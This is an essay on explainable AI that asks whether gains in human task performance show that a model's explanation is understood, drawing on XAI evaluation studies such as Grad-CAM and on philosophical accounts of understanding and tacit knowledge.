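# Can human performance gains show that an explanation is understood?

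## The proposal to measure interpretability by human performance, and the doubt about it

A machine-learning model is a program that turns an input into an output using numbers adjusted through training on examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules a programmer wrote. An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label such as "dog", and a medical model takes a patient's record and returns an estimate of risk. Many of the most capable models are deep neural networks, which pass the input through many layers of simple calculations. They contain so many adjusted numbers that a person who reads them learns almost nothing about why the model produced a given output. Engineers call such a model a black box.

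Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research field that deals with this problem. An explanation, in this field, is information for a person about why a model produced an output. Many explanations are pictures, such as saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affected the output. For a photograph labelled "dog", the map might leave the dog intact and grey out everything else. Other explanations use words. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Tjoa and Guan, 2019) describes a hypothetical classifier that justifies the label "elephant" with "grey" and "trunk". A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the output to be different. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that the loan would have been approved if their income had been higher.

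Interpretability is, roughly, how far people can understand a model, though whether it has an exact definition is disputed. It seems that people can read an explanation easily and still not understand it. Tjoa and Guan discuss a rule-based system for pneumonia patients that produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The rule is easy to read, but it makes sense only to somebody who knows that hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which the rule leaves out. So researchers need some way to test whether people have understood an explanation, and one candidate is to see whether they get better at a task.

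### An invented experiment

Tjoa and Guan suggest that measuring interpretability by human performance may be "an exemplary form of interpretability evaluation", and they illustrate it with made-up numbers. A group of people attempts a difficult classification task and gets 40% of the answers right. Different people get 50% right with explanations from one machine-learning algorithm, and 80% right with explanations from another. The performance gain is the amount by which people do better with an explanation than without it, which is 10 points for the first algorithm and 40 points for the second. By this measure, the second algorithm is more interpretable.

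The test is appealing because it yields a number, works for both pictures and sentences, and doesn't depend on how much a developer likes a method. It would also improve on common practice. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, collected 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found only 128, or 0.7%, that they could confirm had tested their explanations on people. That figure is probably too low. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it would miss a paper that mentions its user study later in the text, and an earlier survey of 300 conference papers by Nauta and colleagues, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five had involved users. But in many of the 128 papers, researchers asked participants little more than whether they thought something was explainable, yes or no, which is an easier test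 to pass than a task with right and wrong answers.

Tjoa and Guan question their proposal in the paragraph after they make it. If the subjects "cannot really explain why they can perform better", they write, then the interpretability "may be questionable". The subjects here fail to explain their own improvement, which is not quite the same as failing to explain how the model works. Tjoa and Guan then raise the question of what kind of interpretability different tasks require, and the possibility that there is "no need for a unified version of interpretability", but they develop neither thought. The proposal and the doubts take up two short paragraphs of a long survey, but they matter a good deal to anyone who wants to use performance as the measure.

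### Where the proposal comes from

The idea of judging explanations by their use is older than the survey. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, the computer scientists Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) observed that researchers were already showing that a system was useful in an application, or in a simplified version of one, and inferring that it "must be somehow interpretable". They thought this reasonable up to a point, but objected that it relied on knowing interpretability when one sees it. They defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". They admitted that explanation still lacked a formal definition, and proposed to work towards one through experiments.

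Doshi-Velez and Kim divide the ways of evaluating interpretability into three. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do a real task: if a system is supposed to help doctors diagnose a disease, the researcher has doctors make diagnoses with it. An important point of comparison is how well explanations from other humans help people with the same task. Such experiments take a great deal of time and expert labour, so they also allow human-grounded evaluation, in which lay people do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. Participants might choose the better of two explanations. They might receive an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, which is called simulation. Or they might see an input, an output and an explanation, and say what would have to change to produce a different output. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human subjects and instead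 measures a proxy for interpretability, such as how few variables a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with human subjects have shown that the proxy corresponds to what people can understand.

The 40/50/80 example comes from the first of these, evaluation on the real task. Doshi-Velez and Kim write that good performance on the real task is strong evidence of success, because the task is what the system is for. Tjoa and Guan restate the idea, starting with two humans. If one person gives another an explanation, and the other then does better at the task, the explanation was useful. They then replace the person who explains with a model, and conclude that the model is "highly interpretable". The step from a useful explanation to an interpretable model may be sound, but the doubt about people who cannot say why they improved is a doubt about whether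 that step is justified.

The test is also in some tension with Doshi-Velez and Kim's reason for wanting interpretability. In their view, not every system needs it. Nobody requires an explanation from a machine that sorts letters by postal code, since its mistakes do little harm or long use has shown that it works. People need interpretability when they cannot fully specify what they want from a system. A lender may want a fair model without being able to define fairness completely, and an engineer cannot list every situation in which a car might fail. A performance score, though, measures only what the experimenter has specified. Doshi-Velez and Kim partly address this by allowing the task itself to be finding errors, new facts or discrimination, so that the score at least concerns the things people worry about. The 40/50/80 example does not do this, because its task is plain classification.

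### What the Grad-CAM participants did

When Tjoa and Guan make the proposal, they have in mind one experiment from *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016). *Grad-CAM* introduced a way to draw saliency maps for neural networks that process images, and tested the maps on people.

The method works backwards from a label. Near its output, the network holds a stack of grids called feature maps, each of which records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. To explain a label, say "cat", Grad-CAM takes the network's score for that label, $s$, and calculates how much the score would change with a small change in each cell $p$ of each feature map $F_k$. The average over the $N$ cells of a map gives that map a weight, $w_k$, and the saliency map $M$ is the weighted sum of all the feature maps with the negative values set to zero:

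$$w_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} \frac{\partial s}{\partial F_k(p)}, \qquad M = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k F_k\Big)$$

The result is a coarse heat map over the image. An older technique, guided backpropagation, produces finely detailed pictures, but for a photograph of a cat and a dog, its picture for "cat" looks almost the same as its picture for "dog". Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the heat map by the guided backpropagation picture to produce Guided Grad-CAM, which shows fine detail only in the region that counts towards the chosen label.

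The experiment used photographs that each contained objects of exactly two categories, with a separate visualization for each category. Applying four techniques to 90 image-category pairs produced 360 visualizations. Each image received nine ratings from a pool of 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers answered correctly 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation. Tjoa and Guan report this difference of 16.79 percentage points as an improvement in how accurately people identified objects, and they count the study as evaluation on a real application.

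The workers were shown a saliency map and asked, "Which of the two object categories is depicted in the image?" They answered, for example, the horse or the rider, and an answer was correct if it matched the category for which the researchers had drawn the map. They were not classifying photographs with a model's help, since a caption in a longer version of the paper (Selvaraju 2016) says that the original photograph was "not a part of the tasks". Selvaraju and colleagues describe their aim accurately enough as finding out whether the maps for different categories look different to people. By Doshi-Velez and Kim's division, this is a simplified task with lay participants, and it is not tied to any application.

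The Grad-CAM experiment had no unaided group like the one that scores 40% in the invented example, and could not have had one, because without a map the workers had nothing to look at. The 16.79-point gain is therefore the difference between two kinds of map. If the workers had to pick one of the two categories, guessing would have given them about 50%, which puts guided backpropagation at or below chance and Guided Grad-CAM about eleven points above it. The invented example also compares two algorithms and declares one of them more interpretable, whereas the Grad-CAM experiment applied every technique to the same two networks, so the improvement was in the maps. A map could also raise scores without having anything to do with the networks, since a careful pencil outline of the horse would have scored close to 100%. Selvaraju and colleagues recognised this problem and checked separately whether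 their maps agreed with the network's behaviour, by covering patches of an image and recording how much the network's score changed. The agreement was better than for guided backpropagation but modest, with a rank correlation of 0.261 against 0.168, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to a judgement that a user might want to make about models. In it, 54 workers saw visualizations from two networks, one of them known to be more accurate, on images that both had labelled correctly. The workers rated which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to +2. The average rating favoured the more accurate network with both techniques, by 1.00 with guided backpropagation and by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. But Selvaraju and colleagues don't report asking the workers in either experiment why they answered as they did, so the study doesn't address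 Tjoa and Guan's concern.

The paper describes one case where people could say exactly what they had learned from the maps, though it is an anecdote from the researchers' own work. They had trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, but it did poorly on new images, with 82% accuracy. The maps showed that the network was relying on faces and hairstyles. When the researchers checked their training images, they found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses and retrained the network, and accuracy rose to 90%. Anyone can state why the explanation led to a better result here, unlike in the troubling case, where the result improves but the reason never appears.

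### The reasoning in three premises

Tjoa and Guan do not spell out how one gets from a higher score to an interpretable algorithm. Written out, the reasoning needs something like this:

1. The explanation raised people's performance.
2. People who improve through an explanation have understood it.
3. Being understood in this way is what interpretability consists in.

It follows that the algorithm behind the explanation is interpretable. Ranking two algorithms, as in the 40/50/80 example, requires a stronger version of premise 2, in which a larger gain also means a better understanding.

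An experiment can establish premise 1 directly, provided it includes people who work without the explanation. Premises 2 and 3 need other support, and Tjoa and Guan's two afterthoughts cast doubt on them.

Some people improve because of an explanation but cannot say why. Their improvement is consistent with premise 1, but it raises a doubt about premise 2, because they may not have understood anything. This doubt assumes that people who understand an explanation can say how it helped them. Tjoa and Guan offer no argument for that assumption, and a defender of premise 2 could reply that people have many skills they cannot describe. However, the scores may also have risen without any understanding, which would undermine premise 2 regardless of what people could say.

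The remark about a unified version of interpretability bears on premise 3. Even if the people who improved did understand the explanation, in whatever sense a better score reveals, it could be a mistake to say that interpretability consists in that, because different tasks may call for different things. In Tjoa and Guan's example, a diagnosis depends on the size and position of a lesion in a scan, and an explanation made of dictionary words might be no use. Doshi-Velez and Kim had earlier suspected that different applications have different needs. Someone making a decision at a patient's bedside has seconds or minutes to consider an explanation, while a scientist with a large dataset may have days. A rejected loan applicant wants the reasons for one decision, and an astronomer wants the general pattern behind the formation of galaxies.

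One can accept either objection without the other. Someone might hold that improving at a task counts as understanding even if the person can't give reasons, and still think that the loan applicant and the astronomer need different things from a model. Someone else might insist on a single definition of interpretability that requires the ability to give reasons.

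## What it takes to understand an explanation

Whether people who perform better because of an explanation have understood it depends on how much understanding requires, which philosophers dispute. It also depends on which thing they are supposed to have understood, because there are at least four things to understand in a single explanation of a model's output, and a person can understand some but not others.

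### Four things a doctor might understand

Suppose a hospital uses a model to analyse chest X-rays, and for one patient it outputs "pneumonia" along with a saliency map that colours part of the left lung red. The doctor might understand the map, in which case she knows that red marks the parts of the X-ray that most raised the model's score for pneumonia, which may not be the parts that look most diseased. She might understand why the model output "pneumonia" here and what it would output for other X-rays. She might understand the disease, including why an infected lung shows up white. And if her diagnoses have become more accurate since she started seeing the maps, she might understand why she has improved.

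A doctor can have any one of these without the others. One doctor has taken the software training and reads the map correctly, but she can't tell what the model responds to inside the red area, has only a vague understanding of pneumonia, and doesn't know why her accuracy has improved. A second doctor can't make sense of the maps, but he understands the model because an engineer has shown him that it responds mainly to a metal marker that technicians put on X-rays from intensive care, where pneumonia is common. He knows no more than the first doctor does about the disease or about his own results. A third, a lung specialist who ignores the software, understands only pneumonia. A fourth knows she has improved because the maps make her slow down and check the bottom of the lungs, which she used to skip. But she thinks red means healthy tissue, doesn't know how the model works, and learned to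 spot pneumonia without learning why it shows up white.

This last doctor can explain her own improvement, as Tjoa and Guan would want, but she has misunderstood the map. Conversely, a doctor who understands the map, the model and the disease might credit the maps with an improvement that came from practice. So a researcher who asks people to account for their own improvement learns little about whether they understood the explanation. It would be better to ask them why the model gave its output.

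*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), which proposes designing AI systems around what people come to understand, distinguishes understanding a phenomenon from understanding how an AI generates outputs. It also separates whether evidence supports an explanation from whether people understand it. A historian of chemistry can understand the old theory that burning things release phlogiston, but nobody understands fire through that theory, because phlogiston does not exist. Similarly, a doctor can read a map perfectly and still misunderstand the model if the map misrepresents it.

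Different kinds of explanation may also give different kinds of understanding. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on open problems in the field, says that an explanation of one output gives understanding of why that output occurred, while a simplified stand-in for the whole model gives a broader understanding. Philosophers call the broader kind objectual understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives examples from the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig, such as understanding the presidency or politics. The philosophical accounts most relevant to performance gains concern the narrower kind, explanatory understanding, which means understanding why something is so.

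### Grasping an explanation

People can know the right explanation of something without understanding it. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, imagines that every gauge in his Volkswagen has gone dead, and a mechanic tells him that the ignition switch is bad. He now has an excellent reason to believe that the switch is the cause, but he doesn't see how it could be. Likewise, a student can accept on a teacher's word that a proof explains a theorem, and everything else the teacher says about how the proof works, without seeing how the theorem depends on the steps. Grimm thinks that understanding also requires grasping, and that accepting more claims is not enough to produce it.

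Grimm, drawing on the philosopher James Woodward, holds that grasping an explanation means being able to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Someone who grasps why the gauges are dead can predict how changes to the switch, or to whatever connects it to the gauges, would affect them. In the X-ray case, a doctor who hears that the model output "pneumonia" because of the red area can accept this without grasping it. She grasps it to the extent that she can predict what the model would output if the shadow were fainter or in the other lung. A counterfactual explanation gives her one such answer, so a better test of her grasp is whether she can work out others herself.

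On this account, a silent improver, someone who does better with an explanation but can't give reasons for the improvement or for the model's outputs, may or may not understand the explanation. If the doctor can reliably foresee how the output would change, she has the ability Grimm describes, and she could show it by pointing or by making predictions. If she has only learned that the model tends to be right when the red area is small, she can foresee very little. Grimm says that people who understand something can typically say what makes them think so, but "typically" allows for exceptions.

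According to Kvanvig, whom Grimm quotes, understanding lies in "the internal seeing or appreciating of explanatory relationships in a body of information". On this view, someone who improves at a task without seeing such relationships doesn't understand the explanation, however high they score. Someone who sees the relationships but can't put them into words might still understand it, because Kvanvig doesn't require them to state what they see.

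The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that nobody can understand something without understanding that they understand it, a stronger claim that would help Tjoa and Guan more. Grimm replies with an example. Your refrigerator is warm inside, its light is off, and its cord lies unplugged on the floor, so you think you understand why it stopped. In fact a short circuit stopped it, and somebody unplugged it afterwards for fear of fire. You were wrong to think you understood, and you couldn't have discovered this by introspection. The example is a good argument against trusting the feeling of understanding, but it doesn't show that people can understand without realising it, which a defender of the silent improver needs to establish.

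Kvanvig and Grimm also disagree about whether someone can come to understand something by luck. Kvanvig describes a reader who happens to pick the one accurate history of the Comanche people from a shelf of books full of errors, and thinks this reader understands why the Comanches dominated the southern plains. Grimm thinks it matters where a belief came from. In one of his examples, a drug makes Albert hallucinate that his dog has bumped a table and broken a vase, just as the dog really does it. Albert has the right explanation, but he could as easily have hallucinated a cat, so Grimm denies that he understands why the vase fell. Similarly, faulty software might produce a saliency map that marks the right part of the lung by coincidence. A doctor who believed the map would be right about the model, and might even diagnose better, without understanding the model in Grimm's sense.

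### Abilities, use and knowledge

The philosopher Alison Hills breaks understanding why into a set of abilities, including following someone else's explanation, explaining the matter in one's own words, drawing the right conclusion from the reasons, and doing the same in a similar but not identical case. Her account is the hardest for the silent improver to satisfy, who may do well on new cases but fails at explaining. Hills developed it largely with ethics in mind, where it makes obvious sense to require an explanation because people owe one another reasons for what they do. A doctor who treats a patient on a model's advice arguably owes reasons too. But someone who fails to give a reason they owe could still have understood.

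Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, distinguishes finding a theory intelligible from understanding a phenomenon. For him, a theory is intelligible to scientists to the degree that they can use it, for instance by seeing roughly what follows from it without an exact calculation. A doctor who uses saliency maps to good effect has something like this ability. But *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) reports that he has also claimed that to understand a phenomenon just is to have an explanation of it. Being able to use the theory helps a scientist construct the explanation. A silent improver might therefore find the maps intelligible but, without an explanation, still not understand why the model produced its outputs.

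Other philosophers think that understanding is a matter of what a person knows. In *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, Khalifa focuses mainly on explanatory understanding. He measures it by how much of the correct explanation a person grasps and how closely that grasp resembles scientific knowledge, the kind researchers reach by comparing an explanation with its rivals. On this view, the silent improver's higher score is not enough, because she would also have to know some explanation of the outputs. Her silence suggests that she doesn't, although people sometimes know things they can't state when asked.

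In *No Understanding without Explanation*, Strevens (2013) defines understanding why a phenomenon occurs as grasping a correct explanation of it. According to his later paper, *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (Strevens, 2024), a person grasps a property to the extent that they can recognise instances of it, and the grasp improves with accuracy and with the variety of instances they can handle. Dog owners grasp what a dog is because they can recognise one, even if they have no opinion about what makes an animal a dog. A person doesn't have to describe a property to grasp it, so someone who improves but cannot say what they learned could have an excellent grasp of, for example, the kind of shadow that the model responds to.

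But Strevens treats grasp as only a first step. A child who has just learned what a prime number is can pick out primes but do almost nothing else with them. To understand why something happens, a person must grasp all the parts of a correct explanation and how they fit together. On this view, a performance gain could be good evidence that someone has taken the first step without showing whether they have taken any others.

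### Knowing more than one can say

Gilbert Ryle made the classic case against Tjoa and Guan's assumption that people can say what they understand. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is so. A witty person can make and recognise good jokes but can't cite the rules for making them. Ryle argued that the rules could not be the source of the wit anyway. If acting intelligently required consulting a rule first, a person could consult that rule intelligently or stupidly too, so doing it intelligently would require another rule, and so on without end. He also treated understanding as part of knowing how, because a spectator needs some competence at chess to follow a game.

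The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi began *The Tacit Dimension* from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples, quoted in the textbook *Inferring and Explaining*, is that people can recognise a familiar face among a million but usually can't tell how. The textbook replies that people can put most skills into words, though the words are usually vague and sometimes misleading. The disagreement is partly about what counts as telling. *Tacit knowledge second stab* (2020), a draft for a collection on implicit knowledge, notes that Polanyi himself found it hard to say exactly what his slogan meant. If pointing at the right spot and saying "like that" counts as telling, then people have much less knowledge that they can't tell.

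The philosopher Peter Lipton offered a case that is closer to explanation than faces and jokes are. Planets sometimes appear to stop and travel backwards across the night sky. Someone who watches an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, can see how this happens as the Earth overtakes Mars, but may be unable to put it into words. Lipton concluded that there can be understanding without explanation. Strevens rejects that conclusion, but he can still accept that the person understands. In his definition, grasp connects a mind with explanatory facts, and the person may have grasped those facts without forming sentences. The case matters here because a saliency map is also visual, and whatever people get from it might stay in pictorial form.

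Sceptics reply that wordless cases show only skill. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) applies this to simulation, arguing that a person can observe and replicate a process without understanding what lies behind it, much as the man in John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment produces fluent Chinese replies by following a rulebook but understands no Chinese. The reply works well against the examples of the face and the joke, because nobody claimed that recognising a face explains anything, but less well against the orrery. A person could move its planets by hand to show what happens when the Earth moves more slowly or when Mars is closer to the Sun. These are answers to Grimm's what-if questions, and it's hard to see why they would have to be in words to count.

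The dispute doesn't depend on whether knowing how is different from knowing that. Some philosophers, including Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, think it isn't, and that a person who knows how to ride a bicycle knows a fact about a way of riding it. Even if they are right, skilled people know facts that they can't easily state, so the question about words remains.

*Why We Care About Understanding* separates what understanding is from what indicates it. It describes understanding as having an accurate and compressed mental model, in which a few principles cover many cases. Explaining is a social act in which one person tries to pass a mental model on to another. The ability to explain concisely is a valuable sign of understanding, because people needed a way to identify those who could pass on their competence. On this account, someone who improves but can't explain how may still understand,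 but lacks one of the usual signs, so a researcher needs others. One is the pattern of mistakes, since people without understanding tend to fail erratically.

It seems that people can understand something without being able to put it into words, but in practice there are still strong reasons to ask for the words. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) recounts that when Britain feared invasion in 1940 and needed people to identify aircraft, it had a few enthusiasts who were very good at it but didn't know how they had acquired the skill or how to teach it. The training centres had to proceed partly by trial and error. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, Ylikoski argues that tacit understanding may allow people to predict things and interact with them, but that science also requires making it explicit. Other people can't check an insight that nobody has stated. Doctors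 and loan officers, like the aircraft enthusiasts, often have an understanding that they can't share.

### The chicken sexer, the recipe follower and the reciter

Philosophers' favourite example of wordless knowledge is the chicken sexer. Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females soon after hatching, so that they don't pay to feed birds that will never lay. Professional sexers glance for about half a second at the bead, a pinhead-sized bump inside the chick's rear opening. They sort around 1,000 chicks an hour and are right more than 98% of the time. Horsey reports that they often say they have no idea how they decide. One recalled, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." This looks like knowledge for which the sexer can give no reason.

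Real chicken sexers can explain more of what they do than that. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Biederman and Shiffrar watched and interviewed a man who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and he could circle the critical spot on photographs. The bead was convex in males and flat or concave in females, and some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy". Biederman and Shiffrar put this on a sheet that took about a minute to read. Novices averaged 60.5% on 18 photographs before reading the sheet and 84% after, where guessing would give 50%. Those who took the test twice without the sheet did slightly worse the second time. Five professionals averaged only 72% on the same photographs, but these showed many rare and difficult types, and the professionals couldn't handle the chicks. After reading the sheet, the novices also tended to miss the same pictures as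 the professionals, and the correlation rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

So the most famous wordless skill goes into words fairly well, at least for photographs. The novices are also interesting in their own right, because they satisfy the condition that Tjoa and Guan set. They did better, and they could say exactly why: they had learned to look for a round bead. But they had no idea why male chicks have rounder beads, and as far as the instruction sheet goes, neither would anyone else. In Strevens's sense the professionals have a superb grasp of which chicks are male. None of the accounts above would credit them, on the strength of their sorting, with understanding why a chick is male or why the bead differs. Horsey points out that their skill isn't even unusual, since everyone recognises chairs and tigers without knowing how. (The laboratory evidence on skill without words is a separate matter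 from what philosophers make of it.)

Someone can follow a recipe, bake a cake that rises, and recite every step without knowing what the baking powder is for. Strevens gives a similar example from biology. Biologists often model a population as if its members mated at random. When the animals actually mate with their neighbours, biologists may keep the false assumption and compensate by entering a number smaller than the actual population, called the "effective population". A student who wants only to pass the exam memorises the formulas for this number and when to apply each. The student gets straightforward problems right and can say which formula they used, but doesn't know why anyone would enter a number other than the real one.

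Hills and Grimm would both deny that this student fully understands, since the student can't give the reasons or predict what would happen in a case the formulas don't cover. De Regt might allow that the theory is slightly intelligible to the student. Strevens also allows that the student grasps a little, more than a complete beginner does. He thinks the shortfall would show in unfamiliar cases, where an expert could work out the effective population and the student couldn't. He describes physics students similarly. They learn to draw an arrow for the force with which a sloping surface pushes back on a block, and get it right for every slope, but misplace the arrows in other problems. Then the idea "clicks", and they can draw the arrows correctly almost anywhere. Strevens describes this change without mentioning anything the students say.

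The reciter is the opposite of the chicken sexer. Strevens imagines that the biology student has also memorised a definition of effective population and can repeat it, but can't use it to solve a problem. He says the definition helps "not at all". Hills would agree that the student doesn't understand, because the student only repeats the definition instead of explaining it in their own words, and can't extend it to new cases. For de Regt, a theory that nobody can use is unintelligible. The case is harder for philosophers who identify understanding with knowledge, because the student has a correct definition from a reliable teacher and, in the ordinary sense, knows it. These philosophers need to say what knowledge the student lacks, and their answer tends to be knowledge of how the definition applies, which is close to an ability.

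Someone who gives a fluent explanation may still have missed something. In *The Object of Moral Understanding*, Dishaw (2024) argues that in ethics, a person might be able to explain why something is so without seeing how it bears on what to do. A doctor could likewise explain correctly that the model relies on the metal marker, yet still trust its output for a patient whose X-ray has one.

### What researchers on AI have made of this

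Ability accounts appeal to researchers who study how people use AI, because experiments can test abilities. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) adopts one from Speith and colleagues, in which a member of a target group understands something if and only if they have one or several abilities related to understanding, ranging from merely recognising content to designing it. Because one ability is enough, a silent improver would count as understanding if the higher score reflects any ability on the list, and the reciter might too. The advantage is that researchers can say which abilities somebody has without having to decide whether the person has really understood.

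Buschmeier and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, divide the possible results of an explanation into enabledness, which is knowing how to do or decide something, and comprehension, which is knowing that something is so. Either can be shallow or deep. In these terms, the silent improver is enabled but has shown no comprehension. Because enabledness counts as a form of understanding, the claim that people who improve have understood is easy to defend, but it then means little more than that people who do better are able to do better. It leaves open whether they have learned why the model behaves as it does. Buschmeier and colleagues think that people need both deep enabledness and deep comprehension to gain agency.

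The 2023 manifesto suggests that functional understanding, which depends only on how outputs vary with inputs, might be enough for most users in many cases. This is plausible for somebody who wants to know when a translation program makes mistakes. It's less plausible in the hospital, where the model that relies on the metal marker works well until the technicians change their routine, and a doctor who knows only the usual pattern will get no warning.

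Philosophers of science ask instead what people can learn about the world from a model that nobody fully understands. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan thinks that scientists who choose deep neural networks over simpler models needn't give up understanding. She later wrote that a model's opacity does not by itself prevent understanding. The main problem is "link uncertainty", or doubt about how the model connects to what it models. Dermatologists, for example, have plenty of independent evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous. A network that classifies photographs of moles therefore has a fairly secure link to the disease, while one built to detect honesty from photographs of faces would have no such link to honesty.

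Sullivan's argument is more convincing for modest kinds of understanding than for the explanatory kind. If dermatologists can't tell which features of a mole the network uses, they may learn that something visible goes with cancer without learning what, so they can answer few questions about what would happen if the mole were different. Sullivan compares machine-learning models to toy models, which show only how something could have come about until scientists have reduced the link uncertainty. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, disputes this comparison and treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without describing what produces it.

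Many explanations of AI models are simplifications and so not strictly true. The philosopher Will Fleisher compares them to idealisations in science, which can help people understand something despite being false. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as if they took up no space, but it helps people understand how gases behave because that space makes little difference under ordinary conditions. A saliency map shows how much each part of an X-ray mattered but leaves out how the parts worked together. If their interaction barely affected the score, a doctor can learn from the map why the model output "pneumonia". But if the model flagged the shadow only because the metal marker was also present, and the map shows just the shadow, she will come away with a clear, confident but wrong account of the model.

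## What a gain in performance measures

If a doctor's diagnoses improve after she starts seeing a model's saliency maps, she may have learned something about pneumonia, about the model, or about when the model goes wrong. She may also have learned nothing and just agree with the model more often. Her score could be the same in every case, but experimenters can partly distinguish these cases by changing the tasks and the groups they compare.

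### The task, the model and the model's errors

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, sort out what people might be learning with the help of three functions. The true labelling $f$ gives each input $X$ its correct label, so $f(X)$ is "pneumonia" if the patient has pneumonia. The model $g$ gives each input whatever label the model outputs. The error indicator $z$ marks the inputs on which they differ:

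$$z(X) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(X) \neq g(X) \\ 0 & \text{if } f(X) = g(X) \end{cases}$$

A person has an approximation of each function, written $f^H$, $g^H$ and $z^H$. For the doctor, these give what she thinks the patient has, what she expects the model to output, and whether she thinks the model is wrong. Chen and colleagues measure her understanding by how closely her approximations match the real functions.

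They fitted the behavioural tests from 32 earlier papers into this scheme. When people make their own decisions with a model's help, their accuracy measures $f^H$. Simulation measures $g^H$, as do questions about how the output would change if the input were different, or about which features influence it most. Researchers measure $z^H$ by checking whether people follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. In a yes-or-no task where people can see the model's answer, $f^H$ and $z^H$ are equivalent, because anyone who knows that "yes" is wrong knows that the answer is "no".

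The participants in Tjoa and Guan's hypothetical experiment classify things themselves, so their scores measure $f^H$. Even if a higher score always showed understanding, it would show that they understood the classification task better. We would need a further argument to conclude that they understood the algorithm.

Chen and colleagues also prove that once people have seen the model's output, an explanation computed from the model alone cannot improve $f^H$ or $z^H$ any further unless people bring some knowledge of their own. Chen and colleagues call this knowledge task-specific intuition. Existing methods compute explanations from the model alone. Such an explanation carries information about $g$, so someone who hasn't seen the output can use it to predict the output better. But it contains nothing about the true label beyond what the model already has, and the proof assumes that the output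 is already the model's best guess at that label.

Their example is an alien who sorts articles by topic but understands no human language. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that this string of characters makes the model output "sports", and so predict the model's outputs better. It still doesn't know what sports are or when the model is wrong, so its best policy is to copy the model. But a human who sees that a model predicts reoffending from a defendant's race has reason to suspect the prediction.

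The proof concerns single cases and people who use their information perfectly, so it can't be used to predict what any real group will do. But it suggests why experiments with explanations have had such mixed results, since the same explanation can help people who know the subject but not people who don't. It also weakens the case for using the 40/50/80 comparison to rank algorithms, because the ranking might reverse with different participants.

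The framework defines perfect understanding as 100% accuracy on such a test. That is convenient for proving theorems, but using it here takes for granted that people who do well have understood, which is the point in dispute. If the screen shows the model's output, everybody can report it correctly, so by this definition everybody understands the model perfectly on that input. Chen and colleagues accept this, and they note that many applications call for a more general understanding of the model. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" off a screen doesn't yet understand why the model output it, on any of the philosophical accounts of understanding why. The distinction between $f$, $g$ and $z$ is useful even without this definition.

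### How scores can rise without understanding

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and people working alone are right 40% of the time. They then receive explanations that reveal the model's answer, such as ones that begin "This is pneumonia because". Someone who copies the answer every time will score 80%, a gain of 40 points, without reading the reasons given for it.

People might also copy only some of the time. If they copy on a fraction $c$ of the questions, regardless of whether the model is right, and otherwise rely on themselves, their expected score is

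$$0.8c + 0.4(1-c) = 0.4 + 0.4c.$$

This comes to 50% when they copy a quarter of the time and 80% when they always copy. So two explanations could produce the scores in Tjoa and Guan's example without being understood, if the one from the "more interpretable" algorithm led people to copy more often, for example by displaying the answer in larger type.

Copying cannot raise anyone's score above 80%, though. To reach 85%, someone who otherwise copies would have to correct a quarter of the model's errors, which requires knowing something about the subject or about where the model fails.

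Explanations can also raise scores in less obvious ways. A saliency map may only direct attention, as with the doctor whose maps made her check the bottom of the lungs. A red circle drawn by a colleague would have had the same effect, and she doesn't need to know why the model responded to that spot. An explanation in words may teach her a fact about the disease that improves her diagnoses even if the model doesn't use it. Whatever it says, an explanation may make her take the task more seriously and spend longer on each X-ray. If she sees the explanations in the second half of the experiment, her improvement may come from practice.

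Each of these possibilities calls for a different comparison:

| Why the score might rise | Comparison that tests for it | What could still explain a remaining gain |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation gives away the model's answer | People who see the answer but no explanation | Attention, facts about the subject, effort |
| It directs attention | People who see a plain marker on the same spot | Facts about the subject |
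| It supplies a fact about the subject | People who learn the fact separately | Attention, effort |
| It prompts more effort | People who see a placebo explanation, which looks similar but carries no relevant information | The answer, attention, facts about the subject |
| It coincides with practice | Other people who do equally many trials without explanations | Everything except practice |

A researcher can also remove the explanations at test. People study examples with explanations and then face new examples without them, so they can't read the answer off an explanation or look where it points. They may still have learned facts about the subject or a habit of looking in a certain place. In a simulation test, where people must predict the model's output, it helps to include many inputs on which the model is wrong. People who have learned only about the subject will give the correct label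 for these inputs and so fail to predict the model's output.

### Answers and placebos

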